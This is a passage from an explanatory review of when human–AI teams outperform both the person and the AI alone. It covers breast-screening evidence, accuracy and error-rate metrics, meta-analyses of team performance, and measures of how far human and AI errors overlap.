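# Complementarity in human–AI teams: how expertise, mental models and error patterns shape joint performance

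## AI-advised decisions and how their accuracy is measured

In an AI-advised decision, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice, which counts as the answer of the human–AI team. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has outlined a suspicious area, or a judge sees a computed estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. Research on complementarity studies when such a team outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. A more accurate AI does not guarantee a more accurate team, because the person may accept its wrong recommendations or reject its correct ones. The AI also can't help with cases that both it and the person get wrong.

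The question grew out of research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. Lee and See reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* (2004) and separated trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. People can rely on automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See wanted trust to match what the automation can actually do. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied the problem in machine learning and found that teams can perform differently with equally accurate systems, depending on how easily people learn when each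 system fails. In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), Bansal argued against the usual practice of giving users whichever model is most accurate by itself. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) supports that argument with results showing that specialised models raised team accuracy by up to 9%, though each was less accurate than the standard model.

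### The decision cycle

Bansal and colleagues break an AI-advised decision into four steps, which repeat for every case *t*:

1. A case *x<sub>t</sub>* arrives. A new mammogram comes up on the radiologist's screen.
2. The AI suggests an action *h(x<sub>t</sub>)*. The software flags the scan as suspicious.
3. The person makes a decision *u<sub>t</sub>*. The radiologist recalls the woman for more tests, or doesn't.
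4. An outcome follows, with a reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. It depends on what the person did, on what the best action would have been, and on costs such as the time taken.

The team's performance is the sum of the rewards over all the cases.

Step 4 is how the person learns when to trust the AI, and in medicine it is often slow. Follow-up tests soon show when a radiologist has recalled a healthy woman, but if the radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, nobody may know for a year or two. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one commercial system on the scans of 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. The researchers could not yet work out how many cancers the readers or the software had missed, because the three-year follow-up was still to come.

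Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between accepting and overriding the AI's advice is a simplification. A radiologist, for example, may respond by looking longer at an area the AI has marked. When there are more than two possible answers, the team can also settle on one that neither the person nor the AI first proposed, a case that *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) covers.

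The timing of the advice also matters. If a radiologist sees the software's marks while she reads a scan, there is no record of what she would have decided without them. The Aberdeen researchers avoided this by having human readers finish their normal work first, with two readings of every scan. Human reviewers then saw the software's opinion only when it had flagged a woman whom the readers had not recalled, which happened 1,345 times. The reviewers overrode the software in 1,290 of those cases, usually because comparison with older mammograms showed no notable change or the marked area looked benign. They recalled the other 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

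### Routing and combining separate answers

Two other ways of using a person and an AI together are easily confused with advice. In routing, a rule sends each case to the person or to the AI, and whichever receives it decides alone. In statistical combination, the person and the AI answer separately and a formula merges their answers. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, distinguish routing, which they call deferral, from integration by who produces the final judgement. In deferral it comes from one party, whereas integration uses the judgements of both. Advice also uses both, but the radiologist merges them mentally and can do so differently from one case to the next.

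Breast screening services have tried all three arrangements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations and compared each arrangement with conventional reading. Most of the studies were simulations on past scans.

- **Advice.** The software marks the image and the radiologist decides. Two studies tried this and together found 31% more cancers, but the uncertainty runs from 10% fewer to 91% more.
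- **Routing.** The software clears the scans it scores as very low risk, or decides how many radiologists will read each one. Cancer detection stayed about the same, recalls fell by 11%, and radiologists had 44 to 70% fewer initial readings to do.
- **Separate readings.** The software replaces one of the two human readers. Detection again held steady, while the effect on recalls varied with the way each programme settled disagreements.

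The rule for settling disagreements can greatly affect results. Campagner and colleagues describe two simple rules. Under one, a case is positive only if both parties call it positive, which reduces false alarms and may suit rare conditions. Under the other, a case is positive if either party calls it positive, which reduces misses and may suit common conditions. Breast cancer is rare among women who attend screening, and in one German simulation in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, the either-positive rule found no more cancers than two radiologists did but nearly doubled recalls, from 13.36% of women to 25.45%. The second figure is a maximum because the simulation left out the meeting at which doctors would normally discuss disputed scans. More elaborate methods give each party a fixed weight or fit a probabilistic model to both parties' past answers.

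Real programmes mix the arrangements. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with over 105,000 women, the software routed each scan to one or two radiologists and also helped them detect cancers (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The results are good evidence about the combined use of routing and advice, but we can't tell from them how much of the benefit came from the advice.

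In most experiments outside screening, the AI advises a human. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

### Accuracy, true positive rate and true negative rate

Accuracy is the share of cases that get the right answer. It counts every mistake the same, so it can hide large differences between models. Suppose that 100 women have a scan and 20 of them have cancer. Two imaginary models read all 100 scans:

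| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged (of 20) | 18 | 8 |
| Cancers missed | 2 | 12 |
| Healthy scans cleared (of 80) | 68 | 78 |
| False alarms | 12 | 2 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 40% |
| True negative rate | 85% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |

Each model makes 14 mistakes, mostly false alarms for model A and mostly missed cancers for model B. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases that a model labels positive, here 18 of 20 for A and 8 of 20 for B. The true negative rate is the share of negative cases that it labels negative. Medical papers call these two rates sensitivity and specificity. The same rates can be calculated for a radiologist, or for a radiologist and an AI working as a team.

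If *p* is the share of cases that are positive, then

accuracy = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × true negative rate.

For model A, this gives 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.86. The formula also shows why accuracy is a poor guide when the condition is rare. In the Aberdeen study, doctors found 117 cancers among 10,889 women, or about 1.1%. Based on the cancers known so far, a program that cleared every scan would have been right for about 98.9% of the women but would have found no cancers.

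Overall accuracy can also hide real improvements. In the Swedish trial, the true positive rate was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with ordinary double reading, and the true negative rate was 98.5% in both groups. If one woman in 100 has cancer, this large gain for women with cancer raises overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A study of a rare condition therefore needs to report both rates.

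A developer can often trade one rate for the other without building a new model. Most classifiers produce a score, which counts as positive if it is above a chosen threshold. Adjusting this threshold is known as tuning, and lowering it catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The Aberdeen software came with four preset thresholds. When de Vries and colleagues used it as an extra check after the human readings, it found 11 more cancers and recalls rose by 11.3%. At the next stricter threshold, it would have found 10 more cancers and recalls would have risen by 9.3%.

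Accuracy alone is not enough to determine which of two models would better advise a radiologist. A miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, and the better choice also depends heavily on which mistakes the radiologist already makes without help.

### The person alone, the AI alone and the team

A study of AI-advised decisions needs to measure how well the person alone, the AI alone, and the team perform on comparable cases. Comparing the team with the person alone shows whether the AI helped, and comparing it with the AI alone shows whether the person helped.

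Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from the experiments of 2020 to 2023. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with AI advice, a gain of 14 percentage points. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so the team was still four points less accurate than the AI. The same researchers ran a bird identification task with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with AI advice. This team met the test for complementarity because it was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone.

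Most studies still don't measure how the AI performs alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating review of experiments with generative AI, gathered 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people without it. Only 171 of these, under 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone, and those 171 may differ from the rest in ways nobody has checked.

Some encouraging results are hard to interpret because they don't include the AI's accuracy alone on the same cases. The European Society of Breast Imaging's 2025 practice recommendations, *ESR Essentials*, cite a study in which AI support raised radiologists' true positive rate from 83% to 86% and their true negative rate from 77% to 79%. The same software working alone had outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists in other datasets. Because these results come from different studies, they don't show whether the software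 alone would have matched or beaten the supported radiologists on the same scans.

There are some fair reasons to omit AI-only results. Sossavi and colleagues left them out of their pooled figures because no clinic uses AI alone. An AI also can't complete some tasks alone, and even when it can, its score covers only the cases it can process. The Aberdeen software could not read 10.4% of the women's examinations it received, so any figure for its accuracy excludes them.

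### Why keep a person when the AI is more accurate?

There are several reasons to keep a person involved even when the AI alone is more accurate than the team. None of them depends on the person improving accuracy, and keeping the person can reduce it. In the hotel review task, the team was four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

The law is one reason people stay involved in AI-advised decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Article 14 doesn't say that a person must decide every case. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled, after a 2026 amendment, that AI-enabled medical devices fall under the high-risk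 rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, these rules apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the Act's other high-risk uses. In the US, the federal regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition, set licensing, experience and education requirements for the "interpreting physicians" who read mammograms.

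Responsibility is another reason for a human to make the final decision. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that the human remains accountable for that decision in most advice settings, and a patient who has been harmed will want an explanation from someone who can give one. Values also matter. Training a model to detect cancer does not settle how much worry or how many needless biopsies one more early detection is worth, and patients may disagree about that. The Aberdeen researchers asked women who attend screening and staff who read the scans for their preferences, and designed their study so that the AI supported human decisions rather than replacing them.

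An AI that was accurate on last year's scans may be less accurate on this year's. Earlier work at the Aberdeen clinic had suggested that changes to the mammography machines could affect the software, so the researchers paused all such changes during the study. Even so, the software flagged 14.6% of the scans, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The researchers could not tell whether the increase was due to chance or to a machine update shortly before the study began. A radiologist who still reads scans has some chance of noticing when the software's performance starts to change, and can also read any scans the software is unable to.

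## What counts as complementarity and how often it is found

The formal definition of complementarity compares losses. A loss can be the error rate or any other measure on which lower is better. In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán set out the usual definition. Let *L*<sub>H</sub>, *L*<sub>AI</sub> and *L*<sub>team</sub> be the losses of the person, the AI and the team on the same set of cases. The team is complementary on those cases if

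*L*<sub>team</sub> < min(*L*<sub>H</sub>, *L*<sub>AI</sub>),

where min means the smaller of the two. Augmentation is easier to achieve because it only requires *L*<sub>team</sub> < *L*<sub>H</sub>. Every complementary team therefore shows augmentation, but many teams show augmentation without complementarity.

The size of the gain is Δ = min(*L*<sub>H</sub>, *L*<sub>AI</sub>) − *L*<sub>team</sub>. In the hotel review task described earlier, the AI was wrong on 27% of cases and the team on 31%, so Δ was −4 percentage points. In the bird task, where the people did better than the AI, they were wrong on 19% of cases and the team on 10%, so Δ was +9 points.

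Which comparison matters depends on the options available. If the law or safety concerns prevent a clinic from using the AI alone, it mainly needs to know whether its doctors do better with the AI than without it. If the clinic is free to choose and cares only about accuracy, the better member alone would do at least as well as a team that fails the stricter test.

### Ties, uneven gains and very small gains

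Whether a team is complementary can depend on the loss that the researchers choose, because a team can make as many mistakes as the AI but less harmful ones. Model B in the earlier example missed 12 cancers and raised 2 false alarms in 100 scans. Imagine that a radiologist advised by model B misses 4 cancers and raises 10 false alarms. Both make 14 mistakes, so the team ties with the AI on accuracy and isn't complementary. But if the clinic counts a missed cancer as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the AI's loss is 122 and the team's is 50. The team is then complementary, as long as the radiologist's loss without help is also above 50.

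A team might also tie with the AI while saving money, for example by ordering fewer follow-up tests. Researchers can include that cost in the loss or relax the definition so that ties count. Ferrario and colleagues mention relaxing the definition but keep it strict. If ties count, a person who accepts every recommendation qualifies without contributing anything, because they always tie with the AI. Under the strict definition, no team can qualify when the AI makes no mistakes, however well the person uses it.

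An average over users can also show complementarity when most of them got worse. Suppose an AI and ten people are each right 70% of the time alone. With the AI's advice, three of the people rise to 90% and seven fall to 68%. The average is now 74.6%, so the group meets the definition. An average gain across all patients can likewise hide a loss for one group of them.

A group can be complementary even when no individual in it is. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. Suppose the AI scores 70, half the people score 60 alone and the other half score 80. The weaker half copy the AI and score 70, while the stronger half ignore it and score 80. The average with AI is 75, which is higher than the 70 that both the AI and the average person score alone. Yet nobody scores higher than the better of their own solo score and the AI's. To rule this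 out, a researcher would need to know how each person would have done on the same task with and without the AI, but each person usually does the task only once.

Very small gains also meet the definition. If the better member of a team is wrong on 10% of cases and the team is wrong on 9.5%, the team is complementary. On 1,000 cases that is five fewer mistakes, which could easily be luck, since the margin of error on a 10% error rate measured on 1,000 cases is nearly two points either way. Even a real gain of this size may not be worth having. Ferrario and colleagues propose a net gain,

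Δ<sub>net</sub> = Δ − λ*c*,

where *c* is the cost of working as a team and λ is the smallest gain that an institution demands for each unit of cost. Suppose the team spends one extra minute on each of the 1,000 cases, and the hospital wants at least one fewer mistake for every 100 minutes of staff time. It would need ten fewer mistakes to break even, so its net gain is 5 − 10 = −5 mistakes. A different hospital could reasonably choose another value of λ and reach the opposite conclusion, so a claim that a team is worth its cost means little unless λ is published with it.

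They illustrate the point with a forensic laboratory where an examiner uses software to compare a voice on a robbery call with a suspect's voice. The examiner and the software usually agree, and working together improves the results only slightly. Every extra check has to be documented well enough to survive cross-examination, and the delays add to court backlogs. They think the laboratory should welcome complementarity when it takes little extra work but shouldn't make it a target.

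### Complementarity as evidence of a reliable process

Ferrario and colleagues have broader objections to using complementarity as the gold standard for human–AI teams. It is a yes-or-no measure, so it treats a negligible gain and a huge one alike. It is also relative. If a person is right 50% of the time and an AI 52%, they make a complementary team by reaching 55% together, but few patients would want a diagnosis from a team that is wrong 45% of the time. Finally, complementarity can be measured only once the right answers are known, so a doctor looking at a new scan can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI on that scan.

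They acknowledge that the last objection applies just as much to ordinary accuracy. They add that complementarity is harder to measure in practice, because someone has to record the person's own answer, the AI's answer and how the two arrived at a final answer.

One proposal treats past complementarity as evidence that a team is a reliable process. It draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. On this view, a patient can reasonably accept a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI if the two have a good record on that kind of case when working together in a set way. Other evidence of reliability includes whether the task is well defined, whether someone has validated the system on similar patients, whether staff are trained, and whether anyone monitors errors and retests the system after a software update.

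One of their examples is Jack, a mathematics student who uses an unreliable language model for his homework. He makes it show its steps and checks them against his textbook, so he catches many of its mistakes, and it sometimes catches his. A classmate who copies Jack's answers has some reason to trust them, but would have more if someone had properly tested the model on mathematics. Complementarity is therefore not enough for high reliability. It isn't necessary either, because an AI that makes no mistakes would be highly reliable without it.

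This is a sensible answer to the after-the-fact objection. A patient can't tell from a surgeon's record how the next operation will go, but the record is still a good reason to choose that surgeon. The proposal is less helpful when the evidence conflicts. It has no rule for weighing a strong record of complementarity against poor monitoring, for example, so two regulators could disagree about the same hospital. It does lead to one definite recommendation, that regulators should not make complementarity a legal requirement, because developers would then optimise for a narrow measure and might neglect everything else.

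### The experiments of 2020 to 2023

The best-known evidence on how often complementarity occurs is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported numerical results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measures, which gave 370 results to combine.

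The results came in different units, such as accuracy on images or errors in predicting house prices. To put them on one scale, the researchers used a statistic called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points and the team averages 5 points more than the comparison, *g* is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same *g* can correspond to different percentage-point gaps in different experiments, because it depends on how much scores vary in each.

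| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – person better than the AI when alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – AI better than the person when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

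On average, people did clearly better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of +0.64 means the average person with AI outperformed about 74% of people without it.

About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. The other 34 came from creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The average for creation tasks was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines inspiration, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which an AI can do as well or better. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

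Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference. Teams tended to be complementary when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was more accurate. The researchers hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The pattern may also arise partly because a person who starts far behind the AI has to improve a great deal just to match it. AI advice helped people most in those cases, improving their performance by 0.74 on the same scale, but they still finished behind the AI.

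The overall result is fairly robust. It stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single result, experiment or paper was left out. The researchers found signs that studies showing augmentation were more likely to be published, so the +0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for complementarity.

The average is a poor guide to any particular team, because differences between experiments, rather than chance, accounted for 97.7% of the variation in the results. The year of publication also mattered. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, so the losses may have been fading as AI systems and experiments improved.

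### Reviews of language models

Later evidence doesn't support that hope. AutoAnalysis, the self-updating review of experiments with generative AI, covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the 2024 meta-analysis. In its October 2026 results, Vaccaro and colleagues put augmentation at +0.53. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, drawn from 54 experiments, the team trailed the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Dropping 8 experiments with unusual results reduced the gap to 0.20. These results don't show that teams have got worse since 2023, because the two reviews' intervals overlap and their tasks differ.

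Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the older experiments, but in the newer ones they were associated with larger gains over the person alone. Teams also did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. These comparisons are between experiments that differ in many other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses to test.

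AutoAnalysis also relied on AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, which is an unusual weakness. An agent from a different company's model family rechecked random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which full papers to include, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best ones of late 2026.

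There is much less evidence about doctors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten that qualified. Two of them measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy. Their combined results suggested that clinicians with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the data were compatible with either a large loss or a large gain in accuracy. Two studies that combined diagnosis and management into one score found a gain of 4.88 percentage points, but the plausible range for a new setting ran from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always beat it.

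### What the negative average means

These results are now part of the debate about whether doctors should check AI at all. In a 2026 JAMA article quoted by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together. They conclude that keeping people involved to correct the AI's errors will probably make results worse.

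The meta-analysis supports the first claim as an average over past experiments. It supports the second less strongly, because those experiments tried a narrow range of ways to work together. Vaccaro and colleagues don't think combining people and AI is a bad idea. They note that only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Those three averaged +0.22, but with so few experiments the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

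In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. A typical participant came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with outcome feedback, in which participants were told the correct answer after each case.

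Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback, again using Hedges' *g* for the team against its better member:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results where the AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The figures in brackets are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Across all the results, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. It is much stronger where the AI explained its recommendations, with the data about 21 times as likely if feedback made a difference as if it didn't. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback had no detectable effect. The researchers think explanations are useful mainly to people who can check over time whether the AI deserves their trust.

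This is a promising idea, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and their average could still be zero or below. None of the 74 papers described an experiment that gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers may have offered feedback mainly on tasks that suited teamwork for other reasons. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding other features of the studies to their analysis one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction. They still describe the results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback. Even if feedback works, it won't always arrive in time to help, as when screening misses a cancer.

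Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make a more basic criticism about what participants know before they start. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, they argue that researchers can call a decision bad only if an ideal participant could have worked out a better one from the information given. The participant must therefore know the possible answers, how answers are scored, and enough about how the AI's advice relates to the correct answer.

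A simplified version of their flight-booking example shows why. Participants decide whether to book a flight that might be delayed. They gain $0.50 for booking a punctual flight and lose $1 for booking a delayed one. If they don't book, they lose $0.50 when the flight is punctual and gain $0.80 when it is delayed. If *q* is the chance of a delay, booking is worth 0.5 − 1.5*q* on average and not booking is worth −0.5 + 1.3*q*. Booking is therefore better when *q* is below about 36%.

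Now suppose the AI predicts a delay, and participants know that it correctly labels 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. They still can't work out *q* without knowing how common delays are. If 10% of flights are delayed, then out of 100 flights the AI correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 18, so *q* is 8/26, or 31%, and the ideal participant books. If half of all flights are delayed, *q* is 80% and the ideal participant doesn't book. Participants who haven't been told the share of delayed flights have to guess it, so a researcher who labels their decisions overreliance or underreliance is testing whether they guessed the share the researcher assumed.

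Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these gave participants enough information in at least one condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants. A person paid a flat fee, for example, cannot know which mistakes the researcher will count as serious.

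Berger and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think that pessimism about human–AI teams has gone too far, and some of the 46 studies are also in the 2024 meta-analysis. But the criticism doesn't invalidate the negative average. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that AI advice raised or lowered accuracy, whatever participants knew. If a team was right less often than the AI, however, it doesn't follow that the people reasoned badly, or that better-informed people would have done no better.

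### Two recent experiments that found complementarity

Complementarity does occur with language models. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and then others while chatting with one of two models from 2024, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16, so both kinds of team were more accurate than either the person or the model alone. People even improved on questions that the model could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. The best current models would probably get more of these questions right alone, which would leave less room for a person to help.

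Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed a set of experiments published in 2021, in which 1,621 people saw a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could not ask questions. The team gained only on cases the AI got right, and people did worse with its advice than without it on every case it got wrong. The original experiments had nevertheless found complementarity on average. Riedl and Weidmann estimated that this would carry over to new questions of the same type for two tasks that involved judging the sentiment of a text, but not for a logical reasoning test. A team can therefore show complementarity on one set of questions without being likely to show it on another set of the same type.

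Baek and colleagues found complementarity in a business task. In their experiment, 69 participants in a classroom played a game in which they ran the stock of a single product. In each round they decided how much to order, earning money on sales and paying to store whatever was left over. An optimiser, which is a conventional algorithm that calculates orders from past demand, was available throughout. Each person was due to play three games, one in each of three arrangements, in random order. The researchers also ran the automated systems without people. Scores are profits on a common scale, where higher is better:

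| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Optimiser alone | 0.38 |
| Language model, advised by the optimiser | 0.48 |
| Language model, advised by the optimiser, with human guidance every four rounds | 0.46 |
| Person, advised by the optimiser | 0.47 |
| Person, advised by the language model and the optimiser | 0.53 |

People with both tools averaged 0.534 over the three games, against 0.484 for the better of the two baselines, a gain of about 10%. The "person alone" already had the optimiser, so the experiment measures what a language model adds to a person with ordinary business software. That baseline is harder to beat than a person with no tools, and arguably more realistic. The result also depends on the model. The researchers tested the automated systems with Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, and a stronger model might raise the score that people have to beat.

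To check whether the gain came only from weak players copying the AI and strong players ignoring it, the researchers compared each person's expected score when working with the AI to the higher of that person's solo score and the AI's. By this stricter standard, the average gain was clearly positive in only one of the three games.

They also proved that it is possible to estimate the minimum share of people who gained, even though nobody played the same game both with and without the language model. Suppose that for 80% of people, the better of their own score and the AI's is 0.5 or less, but only 20% of people working with the AI score 0.5 or less. Then at least 60% of people must score above 0.5 with the AI when neither they nor the AI would do so alone. They used the score at which the gap between the two percentages is widest. In the three games, they estimated that at least 60%, 30%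 and 36% of people did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

The records of the games suggest how people added value. In one game, some orders never arrived. The optimiser kept counting them as stock in transit and recommended orders that were too small, and the language model did not always correct for this. Participants often did, by ordering more. In another game, the product was a blazer, and people ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. The language model was capable of both kinds of reasoning and had used them to improve on the optimiser. People helped because they sometimes accounted for things the model missed.

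## How far human and AI errors overlap

In the inventory game, people added value by accounting for things the language model had missed. How much a person can add this way depends on error overlap, the degree to which the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases. If the AI is wrong only where the person would have been wrong too, the person has no better answer to offer.

To measure overlap, researchers collect an unaided answer from the person and an answer from the AI on every case. They then sort the cases into four groups:

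| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | Both right | Opportunity (Ω) |
| **Person wrong** | Risk (*R*) | Both wrong |

Opportunity is the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong, and risk is the share in which the reverse is true. The terms come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which reports an opportunity of 12.7% on a set of AI safety tasks. Campagner and colleagues call cases in which a person correctly spots an AI's error "broken leg" cases, after an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but it doesn't take into account that he has just broken his leg.

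### Opportunity and the oracle ceiling

The oracle ceiling is the accuracy a team would reach if it chose the right answer whenever either party had it. It equals the AI's accuracy plus Ω, and also the person's accuracy plus *R*. Both parties get credit for the cases that both get right, so the gap between their accuracies is just the gap between *R* and Ω. If the AI is more accurate, Ω is the smaller of the two, and the ceiling is Ω above the AI. If the person is more accurate, *R* is the smaller, and the ceiling is *R* above the person. Either way,

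oracle ceiling − accuracy of the better party = min(Ω, *R*).

Take 100 yes-or-no cases and a person who is right on 75 of them. Three new imaginary models are available as advisers:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right alone | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Both right | 73 | 60 | 75 |
| Only the person right (opportunity) | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Only the model right (risk) | 7 | 20 | 15 |
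| Both wrong | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Oracle ceiling | 82 | 95 | 90 |

Models A and B each get 20 of 100 cases wrong. The person is also wrong on 18 of A's errors but only 5 of B's, so the best possible team gets 82 cases right with A and 95 with B. Model C is the most accurate, with ten errors, but the person can't improve on it because they get the same ten cases wrong.

B looks like the best partner on these figures, but the person isn't told which cases B gets wrong. The person and B disagree on 35 cases, and because the question is yes-or-no, exactly one of them is right each time. If they keep the 60 cases on which both are right, the team's score is 60 plus the number of disagreements the person settles correctly. The person must settle more than 20 of the 35 (57%) correctly for the team to beat B alone, and 30 (86%) for it to match C alone.

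If the team settled each disagreement by coin toss, it would get 77.5 cases right on average, fewer than B alone. In general, a person working with a more accurate AI can outperform it only by settling more than *R*/(Ω + *R*) of their disagreements correctly. For model A that threshold is 7 out of 9, or 78%, and the team could get at most two more cases right than A alone. Low overlap in errors makes a good team possible, but a clinic whose doctors can't tell when B is wrong would do better with C.

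The ceiling applies only to teams that choose between the human's answer and the AI's. When a question has more than two possible answers, a team can exceed the ceiling by settling on an answer that neither gave.

### Measuring overlap

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which the two parties are both right or both wrong. It is misleading when both are accurate. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 90.25% of cases and both are wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. The person in the example agrees with model A about as often, on 91% of cases. But the person is right on 95% of the AI's errors in the first case and on only 10% in the second.

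Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in a paper also called *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency. If the parties' accuracies are *h* and *a*, the agreement expected by chance is

*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*).

Error consistency is the observed agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

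A κ of 0 means the two sets of errors overlap as much as chance would produce, 1 means they fall on exactly the same cases, and a negative value means they tend to fall on different cases. For model A, chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65, so κ is (0.91 − 0.65)/0.35 = 0.74.

Other researchers use the ordinary correlation between the two parties' errors, written φ when each answer is simply right or wrong. The two measures are equal when the parties are equally accurate and usually close otherwise:

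| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with the person | 91% | 65% | 85% |
| Error consistency, κ | 0.74 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Error correlation, φ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.58 |

Neither measure is a substitute for opportunity. Model C has a lower κ than model A but leaves the person nothing to correct, since 0.50 is the highest κ possible for parties who are right 75% and 90% of the time. A formula connects the quantities:

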